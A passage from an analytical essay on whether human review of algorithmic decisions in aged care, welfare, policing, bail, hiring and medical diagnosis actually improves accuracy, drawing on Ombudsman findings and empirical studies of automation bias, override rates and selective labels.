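The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. A week later, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight and accessible review. In a report published on 26 October, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate. Public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results, and the Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless that changed. The department had also not complied with the Robodebt royal commission's two recommendations on automated decisions.

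EconoTimes notes that the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so it is not evidence that the algorithm is usually wrong. The finding about authority still holds, because any questionnaire will give some people the wrong result, and under the present law an assessor who notices an error cannot change the person's class. How much the government should spend on a remedy, however, depends on the error rate.

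Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the system to Robodebt. Both systems removed human judgement, but Robodebt's averaging rule was unlawful from the start, whereas aged care law requires the delegate to follow the prescribed procedure. If a court found that the algorithm had been applied correctly, it might have no ground to help Whitby, so a remedy for her probably has to come from Parliament or the minister.

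### The Senate's bill and the government's alternative

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore assessors' power to override results, co-sponsored by the Greens, the Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill would let qualified assessors replace a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. It would also require more transparent decision notices and let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 have a backdated reassessment. The Labor government opposed the bill. The bill had not changed the law by late October, when the Ombudsman found that assessors still lacked the power.

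Just before the vote, the government promised human intervention in "outlier" cases. Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said the government would design its own mechanism, with consultation to follow over the winter. Critics wanted professional judgement available in every assessment. HelloCare (2026) called the government's plan a modest administrative fix and recalled that assessors had originally expected to keep their clinical judgement. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, regards the system as a betrayal of what the group intended.

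By then the government had already made an exception for people with motor neurone disease and introduced a temporary workaround involving a second assessment. The opposition's Anne Ruston argued that these measures prove the tool doesn't work: "Either the IAT works, or it doesn't." But a tool can suit most people and still need exceptions. Still, an exception for one diagnosis is another fixed rule, and it doesn't help Whitby, who has a different disease that may progress just as fast.

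The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, EconoTimes reports. Independent reviewers will also examine how the tool sets classes and priorities, and the government is due to publish their report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

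### Free override, upward override or escalation

These proposals amount to three designs. A free override lets the official raise or lower the class. The Senate's bill allows only increases. Under escalation, the assessor refers a disputed result to a specialist, who decides.

An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose the algorithm puts 1,000 people in class 4, of whom 900 belong there, 60 belong in class 5 and 40 in class 3. Assessors notice half of the mistakes in each direction. They also disagree with 45 of the correct results, and would move 30 of those people to a higher class and 15 to a lower one. A specialist who reviews a dispute decides it correctly nine times out of ten.

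| Design | People with too little | People with too much | Total errors | Extra funding per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 60 | 40 | 100 | None |
| Free override | 45 | 50 | 95 | A$330,000 |
| Upward override only | 30 | 70 | 100 | A$600,000 |
| Escalation of all 60 requests for an increase | 33 | 43 | 76 | A$300,000 |
| Escalation of only 20 of those requests | 51 | 41 | 92 | A$100,000 |

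The free override harms consistency most, because a person's budget could again be higher or lower depending on which assessor visits. It can also make people afraid to speak openly, since an assessor who hears that a neighbour helps with the shopping could cut the budget. Its advantage is that someone who has seen how the applicant lives decides unusual cases. The Ombudsman's version limits the harm by requiring grounds for an override and giving the power to the delegate, who may not have met the applicant.

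Letting assessors raise the result but not lower it removes that fear and leaves the fewest people with too little care. It is also the most expensive design and doesn't reduce the total number of errors in this example. Families would press assessors for increases, and assessors would have no reason to resist, since they don't pay for them. With a fixed budget, each increase leaves less money for people still in the queue. The bill's supporters can reasonably answer that the two kinds of error shouldn't count equally, because too little care may put someone in hospital, whereas too much mostly wastes money.

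Escalation is the best of the three for consistency, because a small team sees many disputes and can compare them. The team could also tell the department when the same fault recurs. Escalation's advantage depends on the specialist being better than the assessor and on how many cases get through. If the specialist were right only half the time, the total would return to 100 errors. If a strict definition of "exceptional" admits only 20 of the 60 requests, most of the benefit disappears, however good the specialist is. This is the main risk in the government's plan for January.

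The other risk is delay, and a person with a fast-moving disease can't wait long for an assessment. The audit office counted about 113,150 people waiting for one in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. If specialists come from the same workforce, each referral will lengthen that queue, and so will the backdated reassessments in the Senate's bill.

It would make sense to combine the two designs the Senate and the government are arguing about. The assessor could provisionally raise a class or priority, giving written reasons, and the specialist would confirm or reverse the change. Whitby would get the class 5 budget while the specialist read her file. If the specialist took a month and decided that class 3 had been right, the mistake would have cost about A$1,480.

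## Officials who approve each recommendation

In Australia's aged care system, an official signs a result that the law doesn't let them change. In the more familiar arrangement, the software only recommends a result, and the official may decide differently. A recommendation to refuse Keane would take effect only once Osei had approved it. How much that protects her depends on what he sees, how long he has to decide and how much work it takes to disagree.

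### One file among two hundred

When Osei opens Keane's file, the screen shows "Refuse: 12 points" at the top. Underneath, it lists Keane's points for sitting, lifting and walking, and links to the doctors' letters and the notes of her interview. Osei can approve the refusal with one click. To award the benefit instead, he has to choose a reason from a list, write a paragraph citing the evidence, and send the file to his manager, who can return it.

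Suppose an official needs two minutes to approve a recommendation and 20 to override one, and the agency expects him to finish 200 files in an eight-hour day. If he approves everything, he finishes with 80 minutes to spare. If he overrides ten recommendations, he spends 200 minutes on them and has less than a minute and a half for each of the other 190 files, so he has to rush those files or miss his target.

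Agencies have good reason to ask for grounds, because otherwise the outcome would depend on who handled the file. But they could spread the effort more evenly by asking for a sentence of evidence for every refusal, including those the software recommended. Osei would then have to write down the evidence about Keane's walking, and would find none in the file.

He also reads the word "Refuse" before he reads any evidence. People agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists as anchoring bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests in *TechDispatch #2/2025* that officials record their own judgement before seeing the software's when the task isn't urgent. This uses up most of the time the software was supposed to save, so it may be realistic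 only for a sample of files.

Officials would produce better records if they wrote down their own assessment before seeing the system's recommendation. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. If the officers had recorded their own ratings before seeing VioGén's, the auditors could have counted how often the system changed an officer's mind.

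### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to stop looking for contrary evidence, because a machine produced it. Osei shows this bias if he doesn't look for the missing letter because the screen already gives a total. The software's errors then get through, whichever claimants they affect. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it doesn't. Osei does this if he approves recommended refusals without reading the file when claimants are from a group he considers lazy, but reads it when the software recommends refusing anyone else. This can produce unfair results even when the software is fair.

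Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm made the prediction and others that a human expert did. If people defer to machines as such, more of them should follow the algorithm than the expert. The first two experiments used ordinary citizens and the third used 1,345 civil servants, and the researchers found no automation bias in any of them.

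The results on selective adherence were mixed. In the second experiment, 12.3% of participants followed an unfavourable prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, compared with 8.6% when the teacher was not from that minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. Among the civil servants the pattern was reversed, with 5.0% following the prediction when the teacher was from the minority and 8.3% when the teacher was not. They took part after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them wary of penalising someone from a minority, so their results do not establish that officials are generally free of this bias.

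The null result on automation bias is also limited. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust a machine more than a person, and officials might rely too much on both. The participants had the contrary evidence in front of them, and the low percentages suggest that most gave it more weight than the prediction. Osei has a quota to meet and has to open a link to see any contrary evidence. The experiments are good evidence that officials don't defer to computers more than to people, but much weaker evidence of how an official treats the 190th file of the day.

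Officials may also use advice mainly to confirm what they already think. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers with sound instincts would reject some of the system's mistakes, but a recommendation that matched an officer's prejudice would appear to give it objective support.

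Other experiments did find people following bad advice. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which 528 Americans screening job candidates mirrored the racial bias of simulated AI recommendations, even when the bias was moderate.

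The difference is probably due to how easily the reviewer can see that the advice is wrong. The Dutch participants had plain evidence against the prediction. A mammogram is hard to read, and two similar CVs give a recruiter little reason to prefer either candidate, so the advice is more likely to influence the decision. If this explanation is right, approval works worst in close cases, where an agency would most like a second opinion.

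### A test with a discriminatory model

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals would correct a model that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe how they first had 528 members of the public act as applicants, who did sums for five minutes and then decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models to predict who would be a good employee or borrower.

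In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay, a few euros, depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third decided alone. Another third had a "generic" model that took account of gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and the rest had a "fair" model that ignored both. The screen showed the model's grade beside each of an applicant's characteristics, such as two minus signs beside "female", and an overall grade at the bottom. The researchers told those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

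Despite the warning, participants were no less likely to follow the unfair model than the fair one. They didn't follow either model closely. They picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the overall grades differed by two steps. Most would have earned more by always picking that applicant. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

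The models still changed the outcomes. Professionals deciding alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also biased choices against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

Even a small influence on reviewers can bias outcomes if it always favors the same group. Suppose a model changes only 5 of every 100 hiring decisions, each time replacing a woman with a man. The recruiters would appear to be thinking for themselves, but over 10,000 decisions women would lose 500 jobs. Frequent disagreement with the software therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are removing its bias.

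The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override recommendations and a way to find out whether their decisions had been right.

The professionals saw the same six characteristics as the generic model. They could not call a referee or ask about a gap in someone's career, which are the kinds of checks human reviewers are best placed to add. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether people correct bias when they have no more information than the software. Osei could do better, but only if he looks beyond the points on his screen.

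### Job centres in Poland

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to *Poland*, a report by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, the software used 24 pieces of data. Eight, such as age, gender and disability, came from registration, and the rest from an interview. About two thirds of people were put in the second profile, which received the most resources. Around 30% were put in the third, for people with serious difficulties such as addiction or chronic illness, and in practice job centres could offer them little.

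Staff could accept or refuse the software's result. AlgorithmWatch cites early statistics showing that they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. It says overrides were rare mainly because staff had no time to consider cases in detail, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. EDPS adds that staff had too little training and no clear guidelines on overriding, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

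The software's accuracy is unlikely to explain an override rate below 1%, because the government's own evaluation found that 44% of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. But the override rate comes from the early period, and while the computer effectively decided in some offices, its result was one part of a broader assessment in others.

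The figure also excludes any influence staff had before the result appeared. The interview questions sounded open, but the counsellor had to match each reply to a fixed list, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. A counsellor who knew the system could pick an answer likely to produce a better profile, and AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to what the unemployed person expected. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry recommended that counsellors conceal the questionnaire and the answer choices to prevent abuse. This gave the unemployed person less chance to correct a badly chosen answer.

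Earlier research had focused on the reviewer's psychology. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a study of this system published in the *Journal of European Social Policy*, uses several research methods and identifies four groups of factors that shape how well frontline staff can oversee software: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. This fits the Polish evidence better than automation bias does, because training on the dangers of trusting computers would not have helped a counsellor whose manager had banned overrides.

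Poland decided to abolish the profiling by December 2019, after its Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have determined what data the tool could use.

### A child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania

Call screeners in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, did resist their software when it was wrong. They take reports of suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which to investigate. Since 2016, a predictive model has helped them by using county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low.

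In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores that screeners saw with the ones the model should have produced. Screeners had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The finding carries more weight than most laboratory results because the cases were real and the errors accidental. Still, screeners were only less likely to follow wrong scores, so some of those scores probably did sway decisions.

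Screeners had evidence besides the score, including what the caller had just told them. That can't be the whole explanation, since Polish counsellors also spoke to the people they profiled. Incentives may have mattered too. A screener who hears a frightening account and sees a low score knows that a child could be hurt if she does nothing. A Polish counsellor risked little personally by accepting a wrong profile, while overriding it could cause trouble with a supervisor. Requiring a supervisor's approval doesn't seem to stop people from disagreeing with a recommendation, as long as the supervisor treats override requests as a normal part of the job.

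### What an official needs in order to disagree

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Competence and time, which already matter under the Article 22 guidelines, should be added to these. If any of the six is missing, the others are of little use. An expert with no time will approve what the software recommends, and so will a clerk who has plenty of time but sees only the score.

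| Condition | Sign that it is missing | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Managers forbid overrides or routinely reverse them | The official's decision stands unless the manager records a reason |
| Information | The official sees only what the software used | Original documents on the same screen, and permission to contact the claimant |
| Competence | Officials can't say which cases the software tends to get wrong | Training on its actual failures |
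| Time | Officials close files faster than anyone could read them | Targets based on how long a careful reading takes |
| Incentives | Disagreeing costs the official more than approving | Reasons for refusals as well as overrides, and credit for errors found |

Incentives are the easiest of these to overlook, because an agency can provide the rest and still reward its staff for closing files. Officials' attention can also fade without pressure from managers. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI of different quality and found that those with a poorer tool learned to work with it better and improved their performance. The more experienced recruiters drove this effect. An agency shouldn't expect officials to stay alert to errors they hardly ever see, though this is no reason to buy worse software.

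To deal with this, airports use software that EDPS describes as inserting images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately telling screeners whether they spotted them. A benefits agency could add one invented claim to each official's queue every day, such as Keane's file with the doctor's letter removed. After 20 working days, an official who had caught 18 of the 20 invented claims would clearly be reading the files. If most officials caught only five, the agency would know that their approval was protecting hardly anyone, and that the fault probably lay in how it had organised the work.

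An agency could have two officials decide each serious case. The European Data Protection Supervisor distinguishes between sequential review, in which the second official checks the first one's decision, and parallel review, in which each decides without knowing the other's view. Parallel review avoids the risk that the second official defers to the first. But both could still defer to the software, which is also a risk in Uber's two-person reviews, so it would make sense to hide the software's recommendation from one of them. Using two officials is expensive, so it is best kept for decisions that could lead to someone losing their home or most of their income.

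Claimants learn very little from a promise that a person approves every result unless there is evidence that the review works. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because organisations use it to reassure the public without explaining what the person does. Green (2022) would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Even an attentive reviewer can overrule correct results, so approval may not make decisions more accurate overall.

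### When the recommendation is a written assessment

Now suppose that what Osei has to approve is a two-page assessment, which a language model has drafted from Keane's 50-minute interview.

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) use policing as an example to explain why an assessment written by a language model is hard to review. When a tool produces a risk score, the reviewer still has a different job, which is to consider circumstances the score leaves out and decide what to do. A language model that writes an assessment does the reviewer's own analysis. To find a mistake in it, the reviewer needs to know what the right analysis would be. That means repeating the work, unless the reviewer already knew the right analysis and so didn't need the draft. Relins and Birks conclude that an agency can't have both the full time savings and meaningful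 review.

Officials can often check the facts that appear in a draft more quickly than they could write it, and software can link each statement to the moment in the recording that supports it. If the draft on Keane contains 12 factual claims and Osei needs 20 seconds for each, the check takes him four minutes.

The argument holds for what the draft leaves out. Suppose Keane says in the 41st minute that she has to sit down after walking 50 metres, and the model omits it. Each link Osei follows will lead to a passage that supports its sentence, but none will lead to the 41st minute. Osei could find many omissions by searching the transcript for words such as "walk" and "metres", but he would miss a remark like "I only get as far as the bus stop".

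Keane could check the draft much faster, because she remembers what she said. If the agency sent it to her before deciding, she could point out within minutes that it describes her walking incorrectly. She might not realise which omissions matter legally, and some claimants are too ill to read two pages closely, so Osei would still need to check it. But showing claimants the draft takes little work, and it is the opposite of the Polish ministry's advice to hide the questionnaire.

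Asking the model to justify its conclusion is less useful than it seems. Relins and Birks cite research showing that the reasons models give often don't reflect how they reached the answer, so Osei would only have a second text to verify. A well-written draft isn't necessarily reliable either. The same paper cites experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which training and prompting that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Those experiments measured persuasion, so the trade-off may not apply to casework. They still weaken the case for judging a model's assessment by how well it is argued, a habit that works better with a colleague's report.

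Relins and Birks recommend pausing the operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers have developed tests for specific tasks. Some of those tests are feasible for benefits. An agency could take 500 recorded interviews, have experienced assessors list everything each claimant said about walking, and count how often the model's drafts omit any of it. A low count would be a better reason to trust the drafts than Osei's signature on each one, but it would also mean that he rarely saw a bad draft. If 1 draft in 100 had a serious omission, he might approve dozens of sound drafts before seeing it, and people stop checking when errors are that rare.

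AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, make the reviewer's job harder. An agent handling Keane's claim might request her records, summarise them, assign the points and draft the letter, asking Osei for permission at several stages. At eight requests per claim and 50 claims a day, he would have 400 requests to review each day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, and points out that agents generate plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them. Asking Osei for approval once, before a refusal, and showing him the evidence would probably protect Keane better than eight quick prompts.

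The same paper warns that people who rely on these systems lose the skills they need to oversee them, and that beginners may never acquire them. Some of its evidence concerns programmers and essay writers, so it is uncertain how quickly this would happen to caseworkers. An agency could guard against it by having each official assess a few claims a week from the recording alone, then having the model draft assessments of the same claims and comparing the two.

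## When human review makes decisions more accurate

An official who reviews software's results can correct its errors, but can also overturn results that were right. If the official introduces more errors than they correct, decisions would be more accurate without the review. For a decision with only two outcomes, such as award or refuse, a short formula gives the net effect on accuracy.

Let a be the share of cases the software gets right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer overturns, and f the share of its correct results that the reviewer overturns. With only two outcomes, overturning an error always gives the right result, and overturning a correct result always gives a wrong one. The correct results that survive review make up a(1 − f) of all cases, and the corrected errors make up (1 − a)c. Adding them gives:

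accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Without review, accuracy is a. Review improves accuracy only if it removes more errors, (1 − a)c, than it adds, a·f, which means more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right.

Suppose Osei overturns 40% of the software's errors and 5% of its correct results. For every 1,000 claims, his review has these effects:

| Software's accuracy | Errors Osei corrects | Correct results he overturns | Accuracy after review |
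|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 84% |
| 90% | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 89.5% |
| 99% | 4 of 10 | about 50 of 990 | about 94.5% |

Osei is equally careful in all three cases, but better software leaves him fewer errors to catch and more correct results to overturn by mistake. With these rates, his corrections and mistakes cancel out when the software is right about 89% of the time. At 99%, his review raises the number of wrong decisions from 10 to about 56 of every 1,000. To reduce that number below 10, he would have to overturn fewer than about 1 in 250 correct results while still catching 40% of the errors.

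The rates would probably change as the software improved. Osei might learn to trust it and override less, which would lower both c and f. The remaining errors might be subtle ones that he would also miss, or ones like Keane's missing letter, which anyone who opened the file could notice. An agency therefore has to measure the rates again after each major change to the software.

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, so they caught errors at a higher rate (c) than they rejected good scores (f). That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that they improved accuracy. Under the formula, when software is right 90% of the time, review improves accuracy only if c is more than nine times f.

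### When a wrongful refusal counts for more

The formula weights all errors equally, but a wrongful refusal would cost Keane most of her income, so it is reasonable to count it as worse than a wrongful grant.

Suppose the software decides 1,000 cases and makes 100 errors, of which 50 are wrongful refusals and 50 are wrongful grants. A reviewer corrects 20 of each but overturns 45 correct decisions. If the reviewer is lenient, those 45 mistakes might be 35 wrongful grants and 10 wrongful refusals. If the reviewer is strict, the numbers might be reversed.

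| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Total errors | Total if a wrongful refusal counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| With a lenient reviewer | 40 | 65 | 105 | 145 |
| With a strict reviewer | 65 | 40 | 105 | 170 |

Both reviewers lower accuracy to 89.5%, but the lenient one is still worth having if a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful grant. Giving wrongful refusals more weight makes the strict reviewer even worse. An agency that reports only its reviewers' overall accuracy hides this difference. The agency also has to decide how to weight the two errors, because data can't determine that.

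### Experiments with people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people, the AI and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is roughly Osei's position.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

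In two tests from one study in the collection, the AI was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they must have overturned at least 5% of its correct answers. Accuracy at identifying birds rose from 81% for people alone to 90% with the AI, which means they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. If so, review works worst where the software outperforms officials, which is also where an agency has most reason to automate.

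These experiments mostly predate language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The collection also excludes work that hasn't passed peer review, so it probably includes few studies of the newest models.

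Neither average applies directly to a benefits office. An agency choosing a system can't pick the better performer with hindsight, and where the law forbids software to decide alone, the comparison with unaided officials matters more. The results also varied widely between experiments. In the 2026 data, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This pattern is useful for design, though the researchers treat it as a hypothesis to test. For Keane's claim, Osei would ask her about her walking and the software would add up the points, instead of both deciding the whole claim.

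### Bail judges

Laboratory participants have little at stake, so evidence from working officials is more useful. Much of it concerns American judges who decide shortly after an arrest whether to release a defendant before trial. Many of these judges see a risk score and a recommendation, which they can override.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges' release decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city that used a risk tool from 2016 to early 2020. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80% the algorithm scored as least risky. This removes differences in strictness, so the comparison measures how well the judge and the algorithm each identify defendants who will appear in court and avoid arrest.

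When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, overriding raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The good judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another of their defendants was arrested for a serious violent crime. An average for all reviewers would hide the few whose overrides are worth keeping.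 An agency could look for these reviewers by testing its staff on files with known answers, and might then let only them override.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges were shown a risk tool's recommendation in a random half of cases. Their decisions differed from the recommendation in about 25% of cases when they saw it and 30% when they didn't, but seeing it made their decisions no more accurate. Following the tool automatically would have been worse than letting the judges decide without it, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. The language model Llama 3, asked to decide from the same data, was also harsher than the judges.

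These findings conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues tested how well an algorithm ranks defendants, after making it as strict as the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a tool's recommendations as given, including the threshold at which they switched from release to bail. A tool can rank people well and still be too strict. A judge who is more lenient than such a tool can improve the results without being any better at predicting. An agency could get the same improvement by moving the threshold.

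The result in Dane County also depended on the weight given to each kind of error. With violent crime as the outcome, the data favoured the judges over the tool as long as a needless demand for bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as a release followed by a violent offence. Many people would think a violent offence more than three times as bad as needless bail, and at those weights the data favoured neither.

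Pressures unrelated to accuracy can also affect when people override recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. That seems likely, since a judge who followed official advice is easier to defend if a released defendant commits a crime.

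### Hiring managers

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated each applicant, but managers could hire someone with a lower rating over someone with a higher one. Managers who made more of these exceptions ended up with worse hires, even when their applicants were similar. The main measure of a hire's quality was how long the person stayed in the job. Time in the job also rose by about 15% when the firms introduced the test.

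This is good evidence against letting managers overrule a test on instinct in jobs where people often leave within months. It is weaker evidence about hiring surgeons or school heads, because length of stay is a poorer measure of performance in those jobs. A manager might also have had a legitimate aim that length of stay doesn't capture, such as finding someone who could start on Monday.

### Doctors and a diagnostic system

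Recent AI is much stronger than the tools in those studies. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case as a doctor would. It uses a simulated panel of experts to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to revise its working diagnosis (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026).

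Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compared an AI system with general physicians on simulated cases in which both had to request the information they wanted. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The emergency results matter more for everyday medicine because the journal selects unusual cases.

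Park (2026), in *의사보다 낫네*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, cites TechCrunch's objection that hospitals would give the hardest cases to specialists or teams, not generalists. Specialists might well have narrowed the gap, but many patients see a generalist first, and for them the comparison is fair.

The study is strong evidence that the system diagnoses such cases better than a generalist working alone. But these figures include neither c nor f, so they don't measure how well a doctor would review the system's diagnoses. Checking a diagnosis differs from finding one. A doctor who would not have thought of a rare disease may recognise it once the system names it, and may notice when another of its diagnoses contradicts a blood test.

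By the formula, if the system is right 83% of the time and a reviewing doctor overturns 10% of its correct diagnoses, the doctor has to correct about 49% of its errors to keep accuracy at 83%. Correcting an error is harder here than in a yes-or-no decision, because rejecting a wrong diagnosis doesn't supply the right one. If generalists could solve 36% of the cases the system got wrong, the same share as they solve overall, and never overturned a correct diagnosis, the combined accuracy would be about 89%. They would probably add less if the system's errors were mostly in the hardest cases.

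A hospital trial could replace these guesses by randomly assigning patients, with safeguards, to diagnosis by the system alone, by a doctor alone, or by a doctor who reviews the system's diagnosis. Park reports that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Real patients may forget symptoms or describe them badly, and written cases don't reproduce this. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1, now an old model, outperformed physicians on real emergency cases in another 2026 study, published in *Science*. Microsoft's result is therefore less likely to come only from the simulation.

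### The outcomes nobody sees

To calculate c and f, an agency has to know which results were wrong. But a bank sees repayments only from people it lends to, and a court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have committed a crime. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It means that an agency can check an official's decision to lend to someone the software would have refused, because it sees whether that person repays, but it can't check a decision to refuse someone the software would have accepted.

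Suppose a bank's officers override an algorithm 100 times, granting 40 loans and refusing 60. Thirty of the 40 borrowers repay, but the bank can't know how many of the 60 refused applicants would have. The officers were right between 30 and 90 times, so the bank can't tell whether their overrides help. Angelova and colleagues found a similarly wide range in real data. When they made only best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

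The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, which let the researchers fill in some of the missing outcomes. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain, so their records show how some of those people behave when released. If, among defendants with low scores, a judge who releases 80% sees 12% misconduct and one who releases 90% sees 14%, extending the line through those points suggests that releasing everyone would result in about 16%. The estimate depends on how far the line is extended, but the researchers got similar results with several ways of drawing it.

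Ben-Michael and colleagues did not need to extrapolate, because they randomly assigned which cases came with the tool's recommendation. In a hypothetical example with 1,000 defendants in each group, judges without the tool release 750 people, of whom 150 reoffend and 600 don't. Judges with the tool release 740, of whom 148 reoffend and 592 don't. Because the groups were formed at random, about the same number of people in each would not have reoffended if released. The judges with the tool therefore demanded bail needlessly from 8 more people and released 2 fewer who reoffended. That is a net increase of 6 errors, which can be calculated without knowing either group's total.

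Benefits agencies can check their decisions more easily when eligibility depends on a present fact. A doctor can still measure how far Keane can walk after her claim is refused. Random checks like those suggested for aged care would therefore reveal c and f, as long as they include refused claimants and take place soon after the decision, since her back may get better or worse. A prediction that she will return to work within a year is harder to check, because refusing the benefit may push her into taking a job.

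### Decisions with no agreed right answer

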